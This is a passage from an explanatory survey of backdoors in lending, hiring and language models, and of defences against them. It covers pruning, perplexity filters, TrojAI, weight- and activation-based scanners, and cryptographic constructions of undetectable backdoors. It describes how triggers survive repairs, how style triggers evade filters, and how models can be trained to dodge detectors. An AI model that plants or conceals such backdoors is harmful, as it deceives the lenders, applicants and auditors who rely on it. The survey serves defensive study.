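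Two advantages for a lender are that the method works with two labels and needs no guaranteed clean data. It needs records that contain the trigger, but these don't have to be the training records. If buyers of a trigger have already submitted applications, the lender can use its own files instead of data the vendor refuses to supply. In the earlier example of bought approvals, 2 per cent of the lender's loans carried the trigger, twice the share that was enough here.

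*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) proposes another method, for buyers who control the training data. A consumer-protection authority gives a supplier the data and knows how the supplier is supposed to train the model. The authority trains a pool of its own models in the same way and measures how much the supplier's model differs from them. A bank that could do this could use one of its own models instead, so the method makes more sense for a regulator checking whether a supplier is honest.

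### Decision trees

Many lenders use collections of decision trees such as XGBoost, and CatBack's trigger also worked on these models. Spectral signatures, Beatrix and the method of Høyheim and colleagues all examine neurons, which trees do not have.

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) reports no training method designed specifically to protect collections of trees from poisoning. General methods apply, such as training many models on small subsets of the data so that poisoned records have less influence on the combined decision. There has been some work on detection. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes EKiML, a tool that can plant a hidden rule in a decision tree or a random forest (a collection of trees that vote) and extract such rules from a suspect model.

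Trees have one advantage, which is that a person can read each path as a list of conditions. A lender could list the paths that sharply raise an applicant's score but apply to very few past loans. However, trees without backdoors also contain many such paths, and XGBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, so it may spread a trigger across paths that each look harmless.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

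A lender that suspects a neural network has a backdoor can try to repair it without knowing the trigger. In *fine-pruning*, the lender runs clean records through the model, disables the neurons that respond least to them, and then briefly retrains the model on clean data. The method assumes that the neurons serving the backdoor are inactive until the trigger appears.

Pleiter and colleagues tried pruning an FT-Transformer trained on the forest data with a one-field trigger. They had to disable half of the neurons in the layers they pruned. That cut the attack's success rate from 99.7 to 1.7 per cent, but also cut accuracy on clean records from 95.4 to 70.2 per cent. Retraining on 20,000 clean records brought accuracy back to 92.1 per cent, and the attack's success rate rose only to 4.2 per cent.

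Accuracy began to fall as soon as pruning started, but the backdoor was unaffected until about 20 per cent of the neurons had been removed. The backdoor evidently relied on neurons that the model also used for ordinary predictions. A lender would also not know when to stop pruning, because it cannot measure how well a trigger works if it has never seen that trigger.

In the CatBack repairs mentioned earlier, Tajalli and colleagues disabled up to 90 per cent of the neurons in the chosen layers and retrained for five passes through the data. The table adds the particle and forest results. It gives success rates after the repair, in per cent, beside the share of records with the target label. A trigger with no effect would score roughly the same as that share.

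| Data set | Share with the target label | FT-Transformer | SAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 24 | 25 | 84 |
| Bank marketing | 47 | 23 | 99.96 |
| Card fraud | 0.2 | 0.15 | 91 |
| Particle collisions | 53 | 64 | 78 |
| Forest types | 49 | 99 | 66 |

The FT-Transformer's backdoor had lost most of its effect on the particle data, since its score of 64 per cent is only 11 points above what a trigger with no effect would get. Tajalli and colleagues nevertheless count this result as a failure of the defence.

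Both studies tested the FT-Transformer on the forest data, but the trigger's success rate after the repair was 99 per cent in CatBack and 4 per cent in the other study. CatBack's trigger covers every field, so it may involve more of the network than a one-field trigger does. The repair also seems to have gone badly, because clean accuracy fell from 96 to 79 per cent and the short retraining did not restore it. No lender would use that model, so the result is weak evidence of what a more careful repair could achieve. The SAINT results on the census and bank-marketing data are more worrying, because clean accuracy recovered completely while the trigger still worked. A lender would have had good reason to think the repair had succeeded.

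Tajalli and colleagues also replaced a quarter of the fields in each test record with random valid values. Clean accuracy dropped to between 50 and 70 per cent, but the trigger still worked at least 91 per cent of the time, so a lender can't disable it by adding noise to applications.

In the second, they simulated a change in the population. They shifted the numbers and substituted rare categories in a quarter of the columns, for all the test records and a quarter of the training records, then retrained the models from scratch. TabNet's backdoor nearly vanished, with success rates of 19 per cent on the census data and 24 per cent on the forest data, both below the share of records with the target label. SAINT's rates were 99 and 92 per cent.

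Tajalli and colleagues suggest that regular retraining could remove triggers over time. SAINT's results are a poor basis for relying on that. Retraining might fail because the poisoned records apparently stayed in the training data, so each new model could learn the trigger again. It would be more likely to work if a lender also replaced purchased records with its own as those accumulated.

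## Detecting backdoors in text classifiers and language models

In text, unlike in loan records, a defender can use a language model to estimate how likely each word is in its context, so a meaningless word inserted into a covering letter stands out. The early defences for text classifiers relied on this and worked well against inserted words. They are much less effective when the trigger is a writing style, because every word fits the sentence around it.

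### Filters for odd words

ONION, a widely used filter of this kind, deletes suspicious words before the classifier reads a text. As *WeDef* (2022) explains, it uses the small language model GPT-2 to measure the text's perplexity with and without each word. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$, the word's score is

$$s_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A word scores high if removing it makes the rest of the text much easier to predict. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold.

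The length of the text matters a great deal, because perplexity is based on an average over all $n$ words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $P$ is the probability the language model gives each word, given the words before it. Suppose a text has a perplexity of 50, and an attacker inserts a word with a probability of one in a million. In a 19-word film review, the perplexity rises to 82, so the word scores 32. In a 600-word personal statement, it rises only to 50.8, so the word scores 0.8, as many ordinary words could. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed for this reason on complete film reviews, which averaged 231 words. A university could probably avoid the problem by scoring each sentence separately.

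That would not help against a style trigger. Wei and colleagues ran ONION on general requests and customer-support tickets, with a threshold based on ordinary texts. The table gives the percentage of texts in which ONION found at least one suspicious word. The ranges cover both kinds of text and the two language models used for scoring.

| Text | Flagged by ONION |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1.5 to 3 |
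| Inserted rare word | 78.5 to 83 |
| Inserted fixed sentence | 8 to 10 |
| Informal style | 1.5 to 11 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.5 to 6.5 |
| Step-by-step style | 0 to 1 |
| Legal style | 0 to 0.5 |
| Biblical style | 0 |

ONION flagged Biblical texts less often than ordinary ones, so a flag was, if anything, evidence that the trigger was absent. A language model had written the triggered texts, and such text is easy for language models to predict. Among the general requests, those in the step-by-step style had an average perplexity of about 11, compared with 19 for the originals. A filter could look for unusually low perplexity instead, but it would also flag letters that applicants had polished with a chatbot.

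Lowering the threshold does not fix the method. In *TrapVLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, ONION caught only 4 of 148 instructions containing fluent trigger phrases. At the most aggressive setting, it deleted words even when this made the text slightly harder to predict. That setting caught 57 per cent of the triggered instructions but also altered 95 per cent of the clean ones, and deleting words this freely in a résumé screener would soon remove applicants' qualifications.

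*BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) cleans the training data instead of the live applications. It starts with a language model that has learned to spot words that do not belong in a text. For each training example, BFClass records the single most suspicious word. It keeps a word as a possible trigger only if the word was always recorded with the same label, and at least as often as a working attack would require. It then looks for other examples containing the word and discards any for which the classifier's decision changes when the word is deleted.

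On three collections of reviews, BFClass found every trigger and removed more than 95 per cent of the poisoned examples with few false alarms. The triggers were fairly common words, which are harder to find than rare ones because many unpoisoned reviews contain them. But Li and colleagues considered only single-word triggers. According to *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, when the trigger is a whole sentence, BFClass removes the sentence's most suspicious word and the retrained classifier learns the remaining words as the new trigger.

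A style trigger would be even harder for BFClass to detect. Among 100 poisoned letters written in a ceremonious style, the most suspicious word might be "hereby" in five and "esteemed" in four, so no word would reach the required count. Even if BFClass did test "hereby", deleting it would leave the rest of the letter just as ceremonious.

Some newer defences do better. You and Lowd found that ONION and three other defences did nothing to stop attacks in which every poisoned example had a correct label. CUBE, which groups training texts by their internal representations and discards the outlying groups, was more effective. It cut the attack success rate on film reviews from 99.7 to 43.5 per cent when the trigger was old-fashioned word choice, and from 99.8 to 32 per cent when it was short, choppy sentences. BadActs and MDP, which filter texts submitted to the deployed model, left the rates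 for these two triggers at 45 to 87 per cent. Like spectral signatures, CUBE needs the training data.

### Counterexamples in the trigger's style

The backdoor in the toy model of personal statements formed because none of the rejected statements were written in the ceremonious register. REACT, a defence that You and colleagues proposed alongside their attack, supplies the missing examples. Once a defender has collected some texts from an attack, they write new ones in the same style, give them correct labels other than the target label, and retrain the classifier. A university would add weak personal statements in the ceremonious register, labelled "reject", to its training data.

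You and colleagues added eight such "antidotes" for every ten poisoned examples, or about 55 texts for the film reviews. The table shows the Biblical style's success rates, in per cent, when the attacker had poisoned 1 per cent of the training set.

| Data set | No defence | ONION | CUBE | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 97 | 98 | 56 | 51 |
| Abusive posts | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 5 |
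| Toxic statements about groups | 99 | 99 | 99 | 26 |
| News items | 99.9 | 99.9 | 18 | 38 |

REACT was the most consistent of the three and caused no noticeable loss of clean accuracy. It still left a trigger that worked on half of the film reviews, which is far too often for a lender. CUBE's results vary so much between data sets that a defender could not predict whether it would help. (ONION had one partial success that the table does not show. When GPT-3.5 had rewritten the film reviews in no particular style, it cut the success rate from 40 to 22 per cent.)

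REACT repairs a backdoor only after someone has found it, because the defender has to know the trigger style. The defender could learn the style from an informant, from paired rewriting, or from a review of approved applicants who later defaulted. A cautious lender might also add antidotes in many styles before finding any evidence of an attack. Covering all 14 styles in the study at the same rate would take about 770 texts, or 11 per cent of the film-review training set, which is manageable. But the antidotes in the experiments had the attacker's own style, so it is unclear whether antidotes in a legal style, for example, would protect against a trigger in the style of a civil-service memo.

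### The TrojAI programme

The defences described so far need either the training data or a text that contains the trigger. In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI to develop detectors for people who have only the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report, gives the programme's conclusions. Research teams practised on published sets of models, then submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen. Each detector had to estimate the probability that a model contained a backdoor, and the scoring penalised confident mistakes most heavily. The text rounds began with classifiers that judge whether a passage is favourable or unfavourable, then moved to other language tasks and eventually to large language models.

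Two strategies emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but it did much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor, needed much more computing power. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Neither strategy carried over easily from images to text, and the teams had to do substantial work for each new kind of model.

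Two results from outside the TrojAI programme suggest how hard it is to find backdoors in language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a weight-based detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a public contest to recover triggers from another language model, inversion achieved a recall of about 16 per cent, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random. Contestants had to recover the trigger itself, whereas a TrojAI detector only had to judge whether a model had one, which may partly explain why inversion looks so much better in TrojAI.

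Inversion is harder on text because a program cannot adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel. With a vocabulary of 49,152 word pieces, there are about 119 trillion possible sequences of three. A search through phrases may also never find a trigger that is a writing style, since a style is not a specific sequence of words.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. They also found that ordinary training often produces exploitable triggers by accident, much like the inherent triggers that Tao and colleagues found. None of the repairs that Reese and colleagues tried could guarantee a clean model.

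### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that detects backdoors in language models without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this by prompting the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat. A backdoored model tends to respond with fragments of the poisoned examples, often including the trigger.

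The scanner picks out strings from these fragments that might be triggers, then tests what each one does inside the model. A real trigger tends to capture the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next word. As a result, the model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output much more predictable, because the model switches from many possible answers to the one the attacker chose. The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

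The scanner needs the model's weights, but no clean model for comparison and no further training. Microsoft tested it on clean and deliberately backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate, but gives no figure. Khilar reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false positives.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. "Approve" is a fixed response, but a résumé screener that answers only "approve" or "reject" is often very predictable even without the trigger, so a sudden drop in uncertainty would be harder to see. A larger obstacle is that the scanner looks for strings. It might well find a layout trigger that reaches the model as a fixed string, such as an odd run of punctuation or a specific sequence of headings. But when the trigger is a ceremonious style, there is no string to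 extract, and the style is spread over the whole letter, so the model's attention has no separate piece to concentrate on.

The leaked fragments might still help a person guess the trigger when the scanner cannot, for example if a screening model kept producing scraps of ceremonious personal statements. The sole evidence on this comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) backdoored a model with a trigger based on topic and tone, looked for such leaks, and found only weak signs of memorisation. A small classifier like BERT would leak no fragments because it does not write text.

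Another scanner, BAIT, looks for an output that the model produces with suspicious consistency instead of searching for the trigger, so in principle the trigger's form doesn't matter. Wei and colleagues tested it on 240 models that they had backdoored using six styles as triggers. It recovered the attacker's sentence from 220 of them, the best result in this section for style triggers, but only from 64 when the attackers took a simple precaution during training. BAIT also gave a false alarm on a clean Llama model, reporting standard web-page code that the model had memorised. The method is suited to detecting attacks that aim to produce a particular sentence. A loan model answers "approve" thousands of times a day for good reasons, so recovering that word would not be evidence of a backdoor.

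### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, which they published in September 2026, compares the suspect model with a public model that the auditor trusts. The auditor fine-tunes the trusted model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect. Those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for the ones on which they still differ. One of the two scores they use for a prompt $x$ is

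$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

where $h_l$ stands for the activations in layer $l$. The other compares only the directions of the activations.

The researchers tested 12 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of which had backdoors, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. One backdoor had a trigger that combined a topic with a register. It responded to people who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not to people who only mentioned the books. No group in the pool contained the full trigger. Even so, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, about six standard deviations above the average, and a group that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise was 2.7 standard deviations above the average. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could have worked out much of it from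 those two results.

This method may also be hard to evade. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the same backdoor to hide from it, the milder attempts reduced the backdoor's reliability from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent, while the Harry Potter prompts still ranked 9th or 31st. They tried this on only one backdoor.

To use the method on a résumé model, an auditor would need the weights, a similar clean model, ordinary résumés, and test résumés in many styles and layouts. The auditor could then see which style or layout makes the two models differ most. An approximate match to the trigger might be enough, which is an advantage over checking whether a rewritten résumé flips a decision. Of the three methods from 2026, this seems the most likely to find a style trigger. It is weak on triggers without meaning, such as a random string, because no similar prompt reveals them. It would probably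 also miss an arbitrary layout code unless the test résumés happened to include it.

The method lacks a measured false-alarm rate. Because it ranks prompts, some group has to come first even in a clean model, and about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5 per cent. The trusted model could also differ from a clean suspect on Biblical résumés because neither the ordinary résumés nor its earlier training prepared it for them. An auditor should therefore run the same test on a résumé model known to be clean, and consider only styles that stand out in the suspect but not in the clean model.

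### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, never runs the suspect model. Suppose that a supplier has downloaded a public language model and fine-tuned it. Subtracting the public model's weights from the supplier's shows what the fine-tuning changed. If the supplier taught the model to watch for a certain word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others. For each word piece $k$ in the vocabulary, the method calculates

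$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in a set of weights and $x_k$ is the public model's typical representation of the word piece at that layer. The first quantity measures how strongly the change acts on the word piece, and the full method averages it over several sets of weights. This score is almost worthless alone, because fine-tuning affects many of the same words whatever the task. Even the scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The second quantity corrects for this by comparing each score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among clean fine-tuned models. The method reports the word piece with the highest corrected score.

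For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the word piece the detector reported was part of the trigger. The test covered two language models with less than half a billion parameters, and each trigger was a two-word phrase at the start of a question. The first version of the detector also flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which changed the size of their weight differences. After a correction for that size, the detector flagged none of the six and still found every backdoor in that test.

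An auditor needs to know which public model the supplier started from and needs at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it. These do not have to perform the same task, so a bank could make them itself. The method also assumes that the attacker does not expect it. In a small test, an attacker who knew the formula could train the model to evade detection without weakening the backdoor.

The method could find a rare word or phrase planted as a trigger in a small résumé model. There is no evidence that it could find a trigger based on style, since Khilar tested only fixed phrases. A distinctive style might raise the scores of a few typical words, such as "hereby", and an alert auditor might recognise the pattern. The method cannot detect most layout triggers because it ignores punctuation and any word piece shorter than three letters.

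### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a regulator scans 1,000 hiring and lending models, five of which have a backdoor. The detector flags 95 per cent of backdoored models and 5 per cent of clean ones, which would be a good result for any method in this section. It would flag about 5 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones. Only about one in 11 flagged models would have a backdoor, and the suppliers of the rest would be wrongly suspected.

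With $\pi$ for the share of models that have a backdoor, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, 9 per cent of the detector's alarms are right. That assumes five in 1,000 models have backdoors, which is a made-up figure, and nobody knows the true one. If half of the models had backdoors, as in many experiments, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. A detector is therefore much more useful to a bank that already has a reason to suspect its supplier than to a regulator scanning a whole market. When backdoors are as rare as in the example, a model that passes the scan is very probably clean, but that was already very probable before the scan.

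The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.5 per cent for half of the regulator's alarms to be real. Researchers would have to scan about 630 clean models without a false alarm to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Khilar's result of no false alarms in six clean models is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 39 per cent.

The regulator could run a second detector on the 55 flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, both detectors would flag about seven models, and four or five of those would have a backdoor. But the errors may not be independent, because a clean model with a strong inherent trigger could easily set off both detectors.

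Detectors that output a candidate trigger are more practical here than those that return only a probability, because the auditor can test the trigger in the same way as a tip from an informant. If adding it to rejected applications changes almost none of the decisions, that candidate, at least, was a false alarm. This test would clear most of the 50 honest suppliers the same day.

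## Backdoors that no efficient test can find, and protections that do not need one

The detectors described so far look for a trace that a backdoor leaves in a model's weights, activations or answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious supplier can build backdoors whose traces no efficient test can find. A test is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible 256-bit key would eventually expose some of these backdoors, but it isn't efficient.

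Their definition compares the supplier's training procedure with an honest one. A test $A$ receives a model from one of the two and outputs 1 if it judges that the model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(F)=1]-\Pr[A(F_{\text{honest}})=1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

where "negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than any fixed power as the secret key gets longer. A test that raises an alarm on 5 per cent of honest models will therefore raise one on almost exactly 5 per cent of backdoored models too, so its alarms are worthless.

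A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient test can detect it by submitting applications and checking the decisions. *White-box undetectability* is much stronger, because it requires that no efficient test can detect the backdoor even with access to every weight and the training data. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so neither type of backdoor can noticeably lower a model's accuracy.

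### A signature check beside the classifier

Banks and websites use digital signatures to prove who wrote a message. The writer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Goldwasser and colleagues use such signatures to put a black-box undetectable backdoor into any classifier:

1. The supplier creates a pair of keys and builds the public one into the model.
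2. The model treats part of each application as a message $w$, one further detail as a requested decision $y$, and some unimportant details as a possible signature $\sigma$.
3. If the signature is valid for that message and decision, the model returns $y$. Otherwise, the ordinary classifier decides.
4. To sell an approval, the supplier signs the customer's message together with "approve" and tells the customer how to write the signature into the unimportant details.

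In symbols, with $F_0$ for the ordinary classifier,

$$F(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the signature is valid} \\ F_0(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

This backdoor is also *non-replicable*, which means that seeing any number of triggered applications does not help anyone make a new one. Each signature is valid for only one message, so a customer could share only an exact copy of her own triggered application.

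A common type of signature takes 512 bits, though, and a decimal digit that the applicant can choose freely holds about 3.3 bits, so the application must contain about 155 such digits. The form in the Snoogle story has only five fields. If the supplier hid the trigger in just the last three digits of the loan amount, the bank could find it by trying all 1,000 endings on one rejected application. The proof fits models that take in more data better. For example, if a model read a year of bank transactions, an applicant could hide a signature in the pence of 78 payments.

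### Tampered random numbers

The white-box construction is more surprising, because the supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that turns each application $x$ into many wave-like features and adds them up:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

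The model approves if the score is positive. The lists of numbers $g_i$ are random and stay fixed, and training finds only the weights $w_i$.

The supplier first picks a secret list of changes, $k$. It then draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an application shifts every wave by half a cycle, give or take whole cycles:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x+k) + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

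Every term changes sign, whatever the weights, so a score of −0.8 becomes roughly +0.8.

Untampered random numbers follow a bell curve in every direction. The tampered ones look the same in almost every direction, but along $k$ they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call them "Gaussian pancakes". Finding $k$ is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on those problems being hard.

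This backdoor is easy to replicate because a customer can subtract her original application from the altered one to get $k$, then add $k$ to anyone else's application. A secret key therefore prevents customers from bypassing the seller only in the signature version. Adding $k$ also reverses the model's original decision, so the seller would have to check that decision first to avoid turning an approval into a rejection.

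Goldwasser and colleagues also give a white-box construction for a simple network with a more common type of neuron. It relies on a different assumption, that a hidden cluster in a random network of connections is hard to find. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say the construction's guarantee is weaker than cryptographers normally require, because a test's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero but not necessarily fast enough to count as negligible.

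### Obfuscated networks and language models

Neither construction is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues achieve both properties for one class of models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). Their opening example is also a bank, which hires a consultancy that sells guaranteed approvals much as Snoogle does.

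The consultancy scrambles the network before delivery and can justify this as protecting its trade secrets. The method, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs are equally large and behave identically, no efficient test can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Before scrambling, the consultancy adds a check that the least significant digits of the application contain both a valid signature, as before, and a secret seed. A *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short seed into a longer string that looks random, must turn this seed into a string stored in the network.

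The seed hides the backdoor. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the stored string has 256. If the consultancy had stored a truly random string instead, no efficient test could detect the change. But a random 256-bit string almost certainly has no 128-bit seed, so the check would never succeed and the network would behave exactly like an honest one. Obfuscation makes the network with the random string indistinguishable from the honest one, so no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from the honest one either.

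Text has no least significant digits, so the version for language models hides the seed in the wording of the prompt. This version omits the signature, so anyone who learns the seed can use the backdoor.

A bank can avoid this attack by refusing obfuscated models. It would lose hardly anything at present, because these constructions are inefficient and far from practical, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

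### How far the proofs reach

The signature backdoor is undetectable only to someone who cannot inspect the model's weights. Eggen and colleagues say that anyone who reads the weights can easily find the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. Finding the check would not enable someone to produce a triggered application, but the bank can reject the model without one.

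Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by the standard method leaves its weights unchanged. However, a bank would probably become suspicious if its fine-tuning changed nothing.

The white-box proofs in the 2022 paper cover networks with one hidden layer of random features, but not decision trees, logistic scorecards or the deep networks that process text. They also assume a malicious trainer, so they do not guarantee that a backdoor will be undetectable if it comes from a broker who can only poison data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves detectable traces.

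Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the random-number backdoor with ordinary scientific software. Their main model had 64 inputs, and the key changed ten of them. The model was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean model. The key reversed 87 per cent of decisions, or 99.8 per cent after they corrected one setting. Six statistical comparisons showed no sign of tampering.

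The experiment shows that the attack needs no special tools, but it doesn't show that a backdoor this small is secure. The lattice results concern what happens as the problem size grows, and Collins and colleagues say that nobody has shown the problem to be hard at the sizes they used. The same uncertainty applies to a loan model with 60 input fields, which is no bigger than theirs.

They also tried a random fake key, which reversed 49 per cent of decisions. This suggests that any change of that size scrambles the model's answers. If so, a rejected applicant without the key could try a few random changes and expect one to work. Bogdanov and colleagues make the more general criticism that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder. The changes are also large. A key of the prescribed length alters each of the ten inputs by about 2 units. If the bank had standardised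 its fields, as is common, that would be about two standard deviations, enough to turn an average income into one of the highest.

Later research covers networks closer to those people use, but each result has a limitation. Bogdanov and colleagues cover some deep networks, but their backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output and doesn't let the attacker choose a decision. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, give a proof for pretrained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues object that this proof compares the backdoored model with a copy with added random noise, which an honest supplier would not deliver. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable.

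Even a perfect proof that a backdoor is undetectable would apply only to tests of the model. A second model or a review of defaults can still reveal the people who bought approvals. Collins and colleagues add that reusing one key might leave a pattern in the stored applications. A bank would need before-and-after versions of applications to see this pattern directly, and it might have them if applicants save drafts or reapply.

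### Cleaning the application first

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. The simplest way to apply the idea is to clean each application before the model receives it.

Suppose a customer asks for £12,437. The bank's own software rounds this to the nearest £500, so the model scores a request for £12,500, but the bank still lends £12,437. The model receives the same input for every whole-pound amount from £12,250 to £12,749, so a code in the last digits has no effect. Rounding changes the amount by at most £250. If each extra £1,000 raises the estimated risk of default by 0.2 percentage points, the estimate changes by at most 0.05 points. With a threshold of 10 per cent, only applicants whose estimated risk is between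 9.95 and 10.05 per cent could get a different decision.

Rounding works only against triggers that lie in details finer than the rounding step, such as Snoogle's trigger and the least significant digits that Kalavasis and colleagues use. It does not remove a trigger that combines a £2,000 loan, a five-year term and debt consolidation. A supplier who knows the step can also put the code into the rounded amounts, but then has far fewer amounts to choose from, since there are 49,001 whole-pound amounts between £1,000 and £50,000 and only 99 multiples of £500.

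Text fields allow a similar precaution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax office whose supplier, Eve, tells tax evaders to vary how they write their address, for example by abbreviating "Street". Software that converts every address to the official postal form would remove that trigger. The office has to run this software itself, because Eve could otherwise let the original spelling through.

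For a letter or personal statement, the equivalent is to have a trusted language model rewrite the text in plain, neutral prose and to score only the rewritten version. This assumes that the trigger is in the wording or layout, not in the facts, and that the rewriting model has no backdoor and ignores any instructions in the text. It should work against a code hidden in word choice, and against a style trigger if no trace of the style survives. Traces may survive, as they did in some film reviews that Yavuz and Gursoy paraphrased.

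The neutral style could itself be the trigger. You et al. found that GPT-3.5's ordinary prose could activate a backdoor, so a bank that rewrote every letter in such prose might activate one for every applicant, though it would notice the surge in approvals. Rewriting the training texts in the same way would help, because the model could not then learn to associate the neutral style with approval.

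Rewriting can also change a date or drop a qualification, so the bank has to check the facts afterwards. A university that wants to judge how well applicants write can't use this method.

### Averaging over altered copies

In *randomised smoothing*, the bank makes many copies of an application, adds a little random noise to the numbers in each and averages the model's scores. If a trigger depends on exact digits, hardly any of the copies will contain it.

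Let scores run from −1 for a clear rejection to 1 for a clear approval, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and write $\bar F$ for the average over all possible noise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that, for any two applications $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\bar F(x') - \bar F(x)| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x' - x \rVert$$

They also prove that averaging adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$ to the model's average error, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the correct answer can change. Doubling the noise halves the guaranteed limit on a trigger's effect but doubles the limit on the added error. About 1,000 copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% probability.

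The limit on the trigger's effect holds no matter how maliciously the model was built. The limit on the error also requires that applications be spread evenly over their possible range and that the correct answer change gradually. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for loans, but the bank can measure the averaged model's accuracy.

Smoothing relies on the trigger changing an application only slightly compared with the noise. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, or use an error-correcting code so that the model recognises a signature even when noise has altered some of its digits. There is also no obvious way to add a little noise to a category such as "tenant".

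Smoothing ensures that similar applications get similar scores, but it doesn't ensure that those scores are right. It can stop a seller whose customers trigger the backdoor by changing a few digits, but not a supplier who favours a secret list of people by making the model approve everything close to their applications. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can therefore say that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors without contradicting the earlier theorem.

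### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper uses a 1980s method for getting correct answers from a faulty program. Suppose a program for adding two numbers is wrong for 15 per cent of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. The numbers wrap around at some maximum, like hours on a clock, so each question is random. All three answers are right at least 55 per cent of the time, and if the user repeats the process with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

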